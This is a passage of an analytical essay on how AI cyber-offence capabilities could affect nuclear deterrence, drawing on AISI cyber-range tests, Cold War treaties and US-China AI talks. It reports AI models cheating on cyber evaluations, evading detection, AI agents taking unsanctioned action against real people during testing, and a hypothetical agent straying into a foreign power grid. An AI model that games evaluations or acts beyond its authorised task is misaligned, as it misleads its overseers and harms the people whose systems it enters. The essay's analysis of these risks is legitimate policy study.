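Most nuclear-armed states could therefore soon run software of this quality. The military capability each gains from it would depend on its intelligence on rivals' networks and the forces it could use to exploit a successful attack. A state may also have a secret model that performs better than any publicly tested model.

### Why a company network is a poor guide to a military one

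Because of a setup error, Zero Energy's models could reach internal services immediately, although they had no login details. AISI had not intended to give them this advantage, and an attacker targeting an isolated command network would not have it. Lohn points out that insiders can do great damage with little technical skill because they already have access. Against an isolated network, recruiting one technician might therefore help an attacker more than a better model would.

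Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a team on duty a long time to notice the intrusion. The newer model, Astra, was also barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, with a success rate of 52% compared with 51% in Irregular's tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's caution that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

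The test also set an easier goal than a real attack would. A model passed once it had an administrator's credential, whereas an attacker trying to stop a launch order would have to understand specialised equipment and keep it disabled at the right moment.

Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own premises, and in that respect it looks more like a military network than a commercial one. AISI calls this unusual today because most organisations rely on outside cloud services. But the resemblance does little to make up for the missing defenders, and the results are more informative about civil systems. Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks by themselves. Zero Energy is therefore more relevant to an assessor worried about a power company than to one worried about missile silos, although Cooling Tower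 remains the closer test of industrial equipment.

A model's failure in a test is weak reassurance, because models improve quickly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* described AISI's results from the end of April, when no model had completed the Cooling Tower test. About two weeks later, a newer version of an existing model had completed it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also expected no model released in 2026 to complete the Zero Energy test.

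Results on one cyber range may not carry over to another. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in AISI's summer comparison, but it later failed every run of Zero Energy. A model that fails a test might also succeed with more computing time, better tools or expert human guidance, all of which a government could supply.

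Scores can also be too high. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an assessor should check how a model reached its goal before counting the run as a success.

### Allowing for countermeasures

The third step is to estimate, from a test score, the chance that a function would fail when it mattered. Suppose A's software succeeds in 95% of simulated attacks. A has a 50% chance of getting it into B's network and a 50% chance of keeping it hidden until a crisis. The software has a 60% chance of working on the real equipment, and its effect has a 70% chance of lasting long enough to be useful. If these chances are independent, the overall chance of success is about 10%.

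A perfect score in simulation would raise A's overall chance of success to only 10.5%. If B's security staff halved A's chance of staying hidden, the overall chance would fall to 5%. Once a model does well in tests, raising its score further matters much less than access, secrecy and the defender's ability to recover.

The best evidence would come from exercises in which the defender's own experts attack a copy of its network while its operators try to keep working. Past attacks are useful for estimating recovery times. The assessor can also use the NCSC's advice after Zero Energy to check, for example, whether the defender has tested its backups and rehearsed its response to an intrusion. The assessor can go wrong by counting a backup that exists only in written plans, or by assuming the defender would do nothing new after discovering the attack. The estimate needs a date, because either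 side could change its software the next day.

### From lost functions to surviving weapons

Suppose B has ten missile submarines at sea, 100 mobile launchers and some missiles in silos. Submarine and launcher crews may fire on their own authority if they lose contact with the government, but silo crews need an order. To escape retaliation, A must destroy every submarine and launcher, and block the order to the silo crews until its warheads have hit the silos.

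In the earlier examples, A had a 0.60 chance of destroying all the submarines, a 0.37 chance of destroying all the launchers and a 0.30 chance of cutting every command link. If the three attempts are independent, the chance that all succeed is 0.60 × 0.37 × 0.30, or about 0.07. Suppose A loses nothing if the strike succeeds completely and 90 if any part of it fails. Its expected loss from striking first is then 0.93 × 90, or about 84.

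A would still lose 100 if B struck first, so under the threshold rule, A's three new capabilities lower its threshold for preemption only from 0.90 to 0.84. A would still do better to wait unless it thought B was more than 84% likely to attack.

Improving all the links together is more dangerous than perfecting one. If A could always block the order, its chance of complete success would rise to 0.22 and its threshold would fall to 0.70. If each link instead reached 0.9, the chance of complete success would be 0.73, the expected loss about 24 and the threshold about 0.24.

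These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, as the table shows. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption | Chance of complete success | A's expected loss | A's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures, independent | 0.07 | 84 | 0.84 |
| Errors partly shared within each force (0.86 for submarines, 0.81 for launchers) | 0.21 | 71 | 0.71 |
| Original figures, with the three attempts succeeding together as often as possible | 0.30 | 63 | 0.63 |
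| Every link at 0.9, independent | 0.73 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Every link at 0.9, with the three attempts succeeding together as often as possible | 0.90 | 9 | 0.09 |

Correlation can also work against the attacker. If the attack on the command links alerted the submarine crews, A would be less likely to find them, and the original 0.07 chance of complete success could drop to almost nothing. Correlation can do less harm if each attempt has a 0.9 chance of success, because the chance that all of them succeed then stays between 0.70 and 0.90 however they are correlated.

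The example also assumes that one surviving submarine would be as bad for A as an untouched arsenal. Suppose instead that there is a 0.07 chance that nothing survives, a 0.53 chance that a few weapons do, and a 0.40 chance that most do. If A's leaders would count retaliation by a few weapons as a loss of 40, the expected loss is 57 and the threshold is 0.57. If they would count it as 80, the threshold is 0.78. Testing an AI model cannot settle which figure is right, but the choice between them changes the threshold by 0.21, more than the drop from 0.90 to 0.84.

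The danger also depends on whether B's weapons need an order to fire. If every weapon needed one, A could prevent retaliation just by blocking the order. A's chance of success would then be at least 0.30, and its threshold no higher than 0.63. Pre-delegating authority to fire therefore protects B in this example. An assessor who multiplied the three figures without checking who was allowed to fire could badly underestimate the danger.

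Rough numbers of weapons are often public, but patrol patterns and launch authority are much more secret. Each side knows its own forces best, so an attacker may be wrong about the defender's rules for delegating launch authority, and the defender may be wrong about how well the attacker can search for its forces.

### What the rival believes

A's real chance of success affects B's decisions only through what B knows or suspects. Suppose A's chances have not changed from the original ones, but B has read about a breakthrough and thinks each link has a 0.9 chance of success. B will think A's threshold is 0.24 when it is really 0.84, and may take dangerous precautions against a strike that A does not intend to launch.

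*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how beliefs about a technology can differ from its performance. In an early "hype period", people expect more from it than it can do. Later there may be a "trust gap", when it works better than they think. The article applies this mainly to states that adopt AI themselves, but it could also apply to their fears about a rival's AI. Hype would lead B to overreact, while a trust gap might leave B calm but unaware that its forces were exposed, which is the dangerous case in the cyber commitment problem.

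The assessor can look for evidence of B's beliefs in its official statements, spending and repairs, and in what its experts publish. Intelligence agencies may also have intercepted conversations or a source in B's government. But B's technicians may know about a weakness that its leaders have never heard of, and its leaders may believe a news report that the technicians would dismiss. The assessor should examine A's beliefs just as carefully, since a government that trusts its software too much may act as if its threshold were 0.24 when it is not.

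### What the rival would do

B might repair the weakness, take one of the precautions described earlier, make a concession or sabotage A's AI programme. The assessor should estimate how likely B is to choose each response, and whether that response would give A a new reason for alarm.

According to the same article, the best guide is a state's confidence in its second-strike forces. States have little reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear systems if they trust their ability to retaliate, but they may be more willing to automate if they doubt it. This is another reason for concern about small, exposed arsenals.

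The article also gives some reasons to expect restraint. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and armed forces usually test new equipment thoroughly because they want it to work. These tendencies may weaken if a government thinks it could lose its arsenal within days.

Doctrine, exercises and war games offer some evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to discovering that a rival's AI could disarm it. But no state is known to have made such a discovery, so nobody can check these predictions against experience. A sensible assessor would therefore give several possible reactions, with a rough probability for each.

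The sixth step can overturn the result of the fourth. A capability with only a 7% chance of preventing retaliation gives its owner little reason to attack. But if it frightens the rival into adopting a policy of launching on warning, it could make accidental war several times more likely. I would call such a capability destabilising, even though it is almost useless for a first strike.

### Warning signs

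Assessors can watch for changes in what the AI can do and in how the states behave. None of the signs below is conclusive, and nobody has tested how well they predict a crisis.

| Sign | What it could mean | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Models begin to defeat networks with active human defenders, or become much better at avoiding detection | Test results are becoming a better guide to real attacks | The testers set up the defences badly |
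| A state builds a copy of its rival's command equipment | It is rehearsing an attack | It uses similar equipment and is testing its own security |
| A state improves its tracking, fast missiles and missile defences together | It wants to be able to disarm its rival | It needs them for conventional war |
| A state suddenly replaces command equipment or disconnects networks | It has found an intruder, or fears one | Routine maintenance |
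| Submarines and mobile launchers leave their bases unexpectedly | Their owner fears a disarming strike | An unannounced exercise |
| Officials discuss launch on warning, pre-delegation or uncrewed nuclear weapons | They are losing confidence in retaliation | They want a larger budget |

The last three signs deserve special attention because they concern the reaction that most affects stability, and because they may appear before outsiders know what caused the fear. Several signs at once are stronger evidence than one, unless a single event explains them all. For example, a large military exercise could send submarines to sea and take networks offline on the same day.

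### Publishing an assessment

Publishing an assessment can cause the alarm it was meant to measure. If A's experts announce that a disarming strike would have between a 7% and a 73% chance of success, B's planners are likely to prepare for the higher figure, even if the experts meant the range as an honest statement of uncertainty. Even if A published a firm estimate of 7%, B would learn that A had studied how to disarm it, and could suspect that A's secret estimate was higher.

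The caveats can also get lost, since a busy leader in a crisis might read only a headline. According to Engadget's headline on Zero Energy, Astra cracked the test in five hours. That was the fastest of 12 runs, which the article does mention, and the median was about three times as long.

Secrecy would not remove the problem, because a leaked assessment could look more threatening than a published one. It would also deprive other operators of information they need to protect themselves. AISI's results came out alongside NCSC advice for defenders. Irregular gave only a general description of the flaws Astra had found and began reporting the details to the organisations that could fix them. A government that found a flaw in a rival's warning network would have a harder choice, because reporting it would help the rival but might reveal a spy.

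Testing itself carries some risk. AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. It ran Zero Energy with the internet switched off. If a state rehearsed an attack on a copy of its rival's warning system and the software reached the real one, the rival would have little reason to believe it was only a test.

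## Which nuclear analogies hold

A government that cannot safely test an AI capability against a rival's real warning system has to reason by analogy, usually with nuclear weapons. It can use five questions to judge how much to trust each analogy.

- Can a rival see the capability and count it? If not, the rival has to plan against whatever it can imagine.
- Does the capability still work after its owner reveals it? Only then can it serve as an open threat.
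- Can the victim tell who attacked? An attacker that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation.
- Can the victim undo the damage, and how quickly?
- Who owns the systems involved? A government can promise restraint only for people it controls.

### The secure second strike

Wohlstetter and Schelling developed the theory of the secure second strike, which also underlies what MAIM borrows from mutual assured destruction. Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defence from 1961 to 1968, made it declared policy. McNamara (1967), in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, defined assured destruction as a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. This ability had to be both real and credible to the rival.

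McNamara made the American threat to retaliate believable by publishing numbers. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers in silos, 656 launchers on 41 submarines and about 600 bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he said that 400 of these could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. A Soviet attack would have had to stop more than four-fifths of the alert weapons to bring the damage below that level. If an attacker could block the launch order, the weapons that needed it could not be fired, however many survived.

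McNamara's test of what a state could still do after an attack also applies to civil systems. Ukraine's power companies passed a modest version of it when engineers restored supply by hand within six hours. But the companies had no means of punishing the attackers, so their resilience deters only by making an attack less worthwhile.

Software is a poor retaliatory force. If a state relies on 100 hidden ways into a rival's networks and 60 of them use the same flaw, one routine update could remove all 60 overnight. The state might not find out until it tried to retaliate. The United States could not have lost 600 Minuteman missiles this way without noticing.

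McNamara also told planners to prepare for the worst plausible case. With missiles, the number of launchers a rival had built limited how bad that case could be. Planners have no such limit for a rival's software, so the same rule can lead them to much more alarming conclusions.

### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Missile defenses can also threaten a rival's ability to respond. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, McNamara advised against defending American cities from a heavy Soviet missile attack. He expected the Soviet Union to expand its offensive forces until they could overcome the defenses, because it needed an assured ability to retaliate as much as the United States did, and this would leave Americans no safer than before. He made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967. The National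 Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused" at the meeting.

In a September 1967 speech, McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon", according to University of Toronto Libraries' *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*. He also used the speech to announce a smaller defence aimed at China.

McNamara's memorandum shows the United States reacting this way to Soviet defences. The Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow and a second system, Tallinn, across its north-western approaches. American intelligence analysts disagreed about whether Tallinn was meant to stop bombers or missiles. McNamara still planned on the assumption that the Soviet Union would defend its major cities by the early 1970s, and the improvements he listed included a new missile with three independently aimed warheads. The United States was therefore preparing to multiply its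 warheads partly because of a defence that might not exist. It is less certain that the Soviet Union would have reacted as he predicted, because the United States never built the heavy defence of its cities that would have tested his prediction.

McNamara did not object to a limited defence, costing about $4 billion, that he thought might save 200 to 300 Minuteman missiles from a heavy Soviet attack. Defending missiles preserves a state's own ability to retaliate and, unlike defending cities, does not weaken its rival's.

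In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could warn of an attack without helping to defend the interior. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that this left each country's retaliatory missiles able to reach the other. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the rationale was that neither side would attack first while it remained open to a devastating reply.

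Missile defence is the most useful of the four analogies for AI. If software made a state's networks and airspace much harder to attack, the state would have less to fear from retaliation, and its threshold for striking first would fall even if its motives were purely defensive. McNamara's distinction still applies. AI that protects a state's own launch orders resembles a defence of silos, and AI that could stop a rival's missiles resembles a defence of cities. But outsiders would struggle to tell which a state was building. The Tallinn system at least had launchers and radars they could photograph, whereas the same software that finds security flaws can be used to repair a state's own network or break into a rival's.

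The ABM Treaty's limits would be much harder to apply to software. Satellites could check for 100 launchers inside a circle 150 km in radius, but nobody could enforce a limit of 100 copies of a program. The treaty also required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)*. The notice period was useful because missile defences took years to build, and even McNamara's limited defence would not have been complete until 1973. A state leaving a similar agreement on software could install the banned program on every base within days.

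### Weapons against warning satellites

China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, and India tested one in 2019. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue that these tests showed the danger to satellites that both nuclear and conventional forces depend on, especially where one warning system serves both. They add that such satellites give leaders information and time in a crisis. Destroying one therefore puts the other side under more pressure to decide quickly, whatever the attacker intended.

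Anti-satellite weapons are the closest of the four analogies in function, because they target monitoring capacity itself. The main difference is that China could demonstrate its weapon and keep the threat, since nobody can add armour to a satellite already in orbit, whereas a state that demonstrated a flaw in a satellite's ground station might find the flaw repaired within a week.

Redundancy, the usual remedy, is also less reliable against attacks on software. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that large numbers of small satellites could make up for losses. Suppose a state has 100 of them, and an attacker's missiles have a 90% chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. But if all 100 run the same software, and there is a 10% chance that the attacker has found a flaw that disables it, the chance of losing them all is at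 least 10%.

A software attack can look more restrained than a physical one because it may do less permanent harm. A satellite blinded by jamming or a software attack, unlike a destroyed one, may recover within the hour. But this does little to reassure the victim in a crisis, because five minutes into the failure the victim does not know that the satellite will recover.

### The stability-instability paradox

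The political scientist Glenn Snyder is usually credited with the idea, set out in 1965, that two states may feel freer to fight at lower levels if each is sure the other will not start a nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin give the example of Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for attacks by armed groups that Pakistan sponsors. They suggest that the war in Ukraine may be another case, since Russia invaded and Western states armed Ukraine while both sides avoided nuclear use.

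The stability-instability paradox helps explain why nuclear-armed rivals sabotage each other's networks. But it is a poor guide to attacks on warning or command systems, because it depends on nuclear deterrence staying intact during lower-level conflict. An operation that damages those systems weakens the deterrence that made it seem safe.

Suppose an attacker would gain 5 from a cyber operation and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If the operation carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, the expected loss is 1 and the attacker gains on average. If the target network also carries nuclear warnings, the risk might be 10%, and the expected loss of 10 outweighs the gain. Because of entanglement, an attacker might not know that the network carries nuclear warnings, and would then go ahead, estimating the risk at 1%.

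Trinkunas and Lin think new technologies may give states a limited way around the paradox by letting them achieve large effects without provoking nuclear retaliation. They point to Ukraine's drones and missiles, but say it is too early to be sure. Russia's threats did slow American deliveries. The United States and its allies then found out what Russia would tolerate by sending more capable weapons step by step and watching the response. This worked partly because Russia could see each step. A covert attack on a network gets no response until the victim finds it, so the attacker cannot learn the victim's limits in the same way.

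### How the analogies compare

The table applies the five questions to each analogy and to AI software that disables a rival's systems.

| Question | Secure second strike | Missile defence | Anti-satellite weapons | Conflict below the nuclear level | Disabling AI software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a rival see and count it? | Yes, though submarines hide their positions | Yes | Missiles, partly; jammers and lasers, less easily | Troops, yes; covert action, no | Hardly at all |
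| Does it survive being revealed? | Yes | Yes, though the rival can build more missiles | Mostly, since satellites are slow to replace | Usually | Often not |
| Can the victim tell who attacked? | Usually | Does not arise | After a missile, usually; after jamming, less surely | Usually, though states use proxies | Slowly, if at all |
| Is the damage reversible? | No | Does not arise | After a missile, no; after jamming, often | Partly | Often, but perhaps too late |
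| Who owns the systems? | Governments | Governments | Governments and companies | Governments and armed groups | Companies own most models and many targets |
| What carries over to AI? | Judge a capability by what survives it | A defence can threaten a rival's response | Blinding a sensor causes alarm whatever the motive | Rivals may fight while avoiding nuclear war | |

Software differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily people can copy it. A thief who stole an AI model could run it on as many computers as he could afford while the owner still had the original, whereas stealing a warhead would give him only one, and its owner would notice the loss.

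Nuclear strategists could also assume that governments controlled the important weapons. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, Iskander Rehman contrasts the Manhattan Project's isolated scientists with today's commercial laboratories. A company might refuse to share a key technology with its government in a crisis, or carry out its own cyber operations against a foreign rival and start a conflict by accident. Cold War arms control relied on detailed knowledge of each side's arsenal, but a government today may not know everything its own companies can do.

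Private ownership also makes it less clear which attacks deterrence covers. A rival could hack a company's servers to hold back the military that depends on them, without knowing whether the government would treat this as an attack on itself. Rehman suggests that the United States publicly declare certain AI laboratories off limits in a conflict. This would reduce the doubt but also give rivals a list of the laboratories that matter most.

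An attacker may also be unsure whether its own software will work. Repeated test explosions gave the nuclear powers good evidence that their bombs would work, but a trial on a copy of a rival's network is much weaker evidence that an attack on the real one would succeed.

### Detecting the first Soviet bomb

A nuclear test also gives rivals information, even if the country conducting it wants to keep it secret. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and said nothing, to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. On 3 September, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles on special filters (Burr 2009). The Americans then collected more air samples, sent material to two laboratories, tested rainwater and asked the British for help. President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

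Detecting the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, was harder than popular accounts suggest. An article in the magazine Cabinet (2009) criticizes them for making it seem as simple as checking an answering machine. The alert on 3 September was the 112th from the American detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. According to Foreign Policy, the head of the CIA could tell Truman on 9 September only that there was abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific. But the debris was physical evidence that laboratories could check independently, and it showed that the bomb used plutonium.

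Forecasting was much less successful. American analysts had thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and a CIA office repeated this estimate three days before Truman announced the first Soviet test. Analysts then overestimated the bomb's military significance. In October 1949, US Air Force intelligence reported that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States, but Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951.

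In 1949, filters on an American weather plane revealed the first Soviet atomic test. Rehman expects nothing similar to reveal the first superintelligence. Governments may take time to agree that it exists, and even in 1949 some senior American officials did not want to believe the evidence. Some AI capabilities are easier to discover than the Soviet bomb was, because companies announce them, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. But a rival cannot learn from such an announcement whether anyone has used the model against its warning network, which is harder and more urgent to find out.

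### Acceleration and distortion

Rehman concludes that advanced AI will "accelerate and distort" deterrence without ending it. By acceleration he means that the old contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them will speed up. AI might help find them by detecting tiny disturbances in the sea or combining images from many sensors, but it could also help hide them by running underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine or inserting false pictures into a satellite feed. He expects the advantage to pass back and forth, as it has in Ukraine, where both armies use many decoys, so any decisive lead might be brief.

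Distortion comes from the growing use of deception. Rehman thinks a state that cannot tell what its rival has may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, or may decide that a first strike is too uncertain to risk. He also worries that a rival could feed a stream of false data to the AI in a state's nuclear command system, which might damage the training that keeps the AI's behaviour in line with that state's aims. He suggests that nuclear powers might eventually put some kinds of tampering off limits for this reason. The danger remains hypothetical, as there is no known case of this happening in a nuclear system.

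The historical case for adaptation is strongest over years, since both sides have repeatedly countered each other's technology. It is weaker for a single crisis, because a state with a brief lead faces "use it or lose it" pressure, and the state it threatens may not survive long enough to adapt.

### Time and confidence

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, written for the 2026 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable, University of Pennsylvania political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability will change over time, because people's confidence in a new technology rarely matches its performance at first. The hype period and the trust gap described earlier should be followed by a third stage, calibration, in which experience brings expectations into line with what the technology can do.

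Armed forces have suffered both from trusting new technology too much and from trusting it too little. In 2003 American crews trusted the identification software in their Patriot air-defence system too much and shot down friendly aircraft. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the technology was mature, and kept their soldiers on slower-firing weapons. Horowitz expects the greatest danger when AI progress is neither very slow nor very fast, and armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system before its serious faults are fixed.

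Horowitz writes mainly about AI that states adopt for their own forces, such as software that helps to detect missile launches. Crews can train with such software for years and learn where it fails. It would be much harder to learn how far to trust a program meant to disable a rival's command network, because its owner might use it only once, and the network would keep changing before then. The overconfidence that Horowitz expects to be temporary could therefore last indefinitely among attackers.

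Horowitz also thinks that perfectly calibrated trust may not always be best. Officers who slightly distrust a good warning system will keep checking its alarms, which could matter when the system is wrong.

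## Agreements and technical measures that protect monitoring and response

An officer who double-checks every alarm still needs sensors that a rival has not interfered with. The United States and the Soviet Union began promising in 1972 not to interfere with each other's sensors, and the rules they made then are the closest thing to a law against disabling a rival's monitoring.

### Satellites that verify treaties

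National technical means are the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check compliance with a treaty. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, START I of 1991 and New START of 2010 repeated the ban on interference. None of these treaties limits the ban to particular methods, so using software to corrupt a satellite's images would breach it, just as using a laser against the satellite would.

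The ban protects a sensor only when it is used to verify the treaty. It probably covers a warning satellite that also records missile tests, but probably not a radar that only watches for an attack. New START also allowed each side to cover and conceal weapons at its missile bases, including some launchers.

A satellite operator would notice blinding at once but might misjudge the cause. In 1975 bright infrared light from Soviet territory reached American satellites, and the press accused the Soviet Union of blinding them. American analysts concluded that the light came from fires along broken gas pipelines. The two governments could raise such suspicions privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, a body they had set up for the purpose. The Soviet Union complained there about shelters that the United States had put over its Minuteman silos, and the Americans eventually made the shelters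 smaller. False data would be harder to deal with through consultation, because a state would have to notice the tampering before it could complain.

The ban has worked well in practice, since neither side is known to have destroyed or permanently disabled the other's satellites, but several treaties that contained it have ended. The ABM Treaty ended in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor, according to Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'*. New START contained the last clause of this kind covering the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. A similar clause in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 protects only the monitoring of underground nuclear tests. China never joined any of these treaties.

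### Notice of interference with warning systems

The 1971 Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War deals more directly with crises. Under Article 3, the United States and the Soviet Union must notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if they see signs of interference with those systems or the related communications. The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between them. The agreement has no expiry date and makes the hotline between the two governments the main channel for urgent messages.

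Article 3 requires a state that notices interference to notify the other side, but it does not forbid the interference itself. Notification gives the other side a chance to deny responsibility, explain an accident or stop. An innocent government would welcome that chance, but notifying a guilty one would reveal that its operation had been found, so the victim has some reason to stay silent while it investigates.

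Under the agreement, each side also judges for itself whether an event is serious enough to report. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger of such errors, but he wrote days later, after the American press had reported the alarm. The agreement's record is hard to judge because nobody outside the two governments can say how often one of them kept quiet about a suspicious fault. Its best feature is that it requires reports a frightened government might want to make anyway.

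### Computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team helps organisations contain cyberattacks and recover from them. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not harm the information systems of another state's authorised response teams, or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. The rule against malicious use matters because a team that also carried out attacks would look like a legitimate target.

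The norm protects only authorised national teams, so it does not cover a company's call centre. In 2015, attackers slowed a Ukrainian power company's response by flooding its call centre with calls. Another of the 11 norms covers deliberate damage to critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the day of the Ukrainian blackout, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow the experts' report.

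A response team would probably notice an attack on its own systems, since finding intruders is its job. Proving which state was behind it would take longer, and there is no penalty for breaking the norm against such attacks. The norm may still work in practice because most governments, at least in peacetime, gain more from having working teams to call abroad than from disabling them. In a war, an attacker that wanted a blackout to last would gain more from disabling the teams.

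### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China's arrangements with the United States are newer and much less specific. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons gives neither side a way to check what the other has automated.

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. American officials had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has written that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

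Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the next was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Public sources do not yet clearly show whether that round went ahead or what it produced. Bessent had told reporters to expect an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

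The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

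The Chinese account is more cautious. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether human involvement would require a commander to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

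Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Even if both governments kept to Bessent's version of the agreement, it would do little to protect monitoring and response systems, because a human officer could approve an AI attack on a rival's warning satellites without breaking it. It would do more to prevent automated retaliation, if the two sides agreed that a nuclear launch always counts as a major operation. The promised risk dialogue could matter more, because it includes Russia and could cover the lapsed ban on interfering with satellites.

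Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

### An AI agent in a power network

Suppose an American company gives an AI agent a routine task, and the agent gains access to the control network of a Chinese power company. Nobody in the American government ordered the intrusion, and it has not yet caused a power outage.

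Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a US company's agent got into a Chinese network, the United States would therefore make the call, but only after the company had noticed what the agent was doing, worked out whose network it was in, and told the government. The company's lawyers might want to delay telling the government. Chinese engineers could easily find the agent first, and under a rule like the one in the 1971 agreement, they would report it. Less time would be lost if both sides were expected to call.

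It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He mainly handle economic relations, and neither runs a power network or commands troops. If the message went to a trade official's office at night, it might not reach the people deciding how to respond until after they had decided. The call might also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

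If the call did get through, the Americans would have to show that the intrusion was an accident. The evidence would be incomplete, and sharing any piece of it would put its holder at some disadvantage.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could not show | Cost of sharing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's record of the agent's instructions and actions | What the agent was told to do, and what it did | That nobody edited the record or gave other orders elsewhere | Reveals trade secrets and weak safeguards |
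| Account and payment details | Who started the agent | Whether that person was working for a government | May expose customers or intelligence officers |
| The power company's network logs | Which equipment the agent reached | Why it went there | Reveals weaknesses in the grid |

If the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, the developer might have no records at all.

An attacker could make the same call and claim an accident, so a call alone is weak evidence. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect the United States to call and claim an accident in 90% of accidents and 60% of attacks. The call should then raise their estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 60%.

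Practical help is more convincing. Suppose the Americans also shut the agent down at once and gave the power company what it needed to remove every trace of it. If they would do this after 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, since it would ruin an attack, the chance that the incident was an accident would rise from 50% to about 89%.

The same help through an incident channel would be less persuasive during a confrontation over Taiwan, when a mistake would do the most harm. If Chinese officials initially put the chance of an accident at only 10%, the help would raise their estimate to about 47%, and they would still think an attack slightly more likely.

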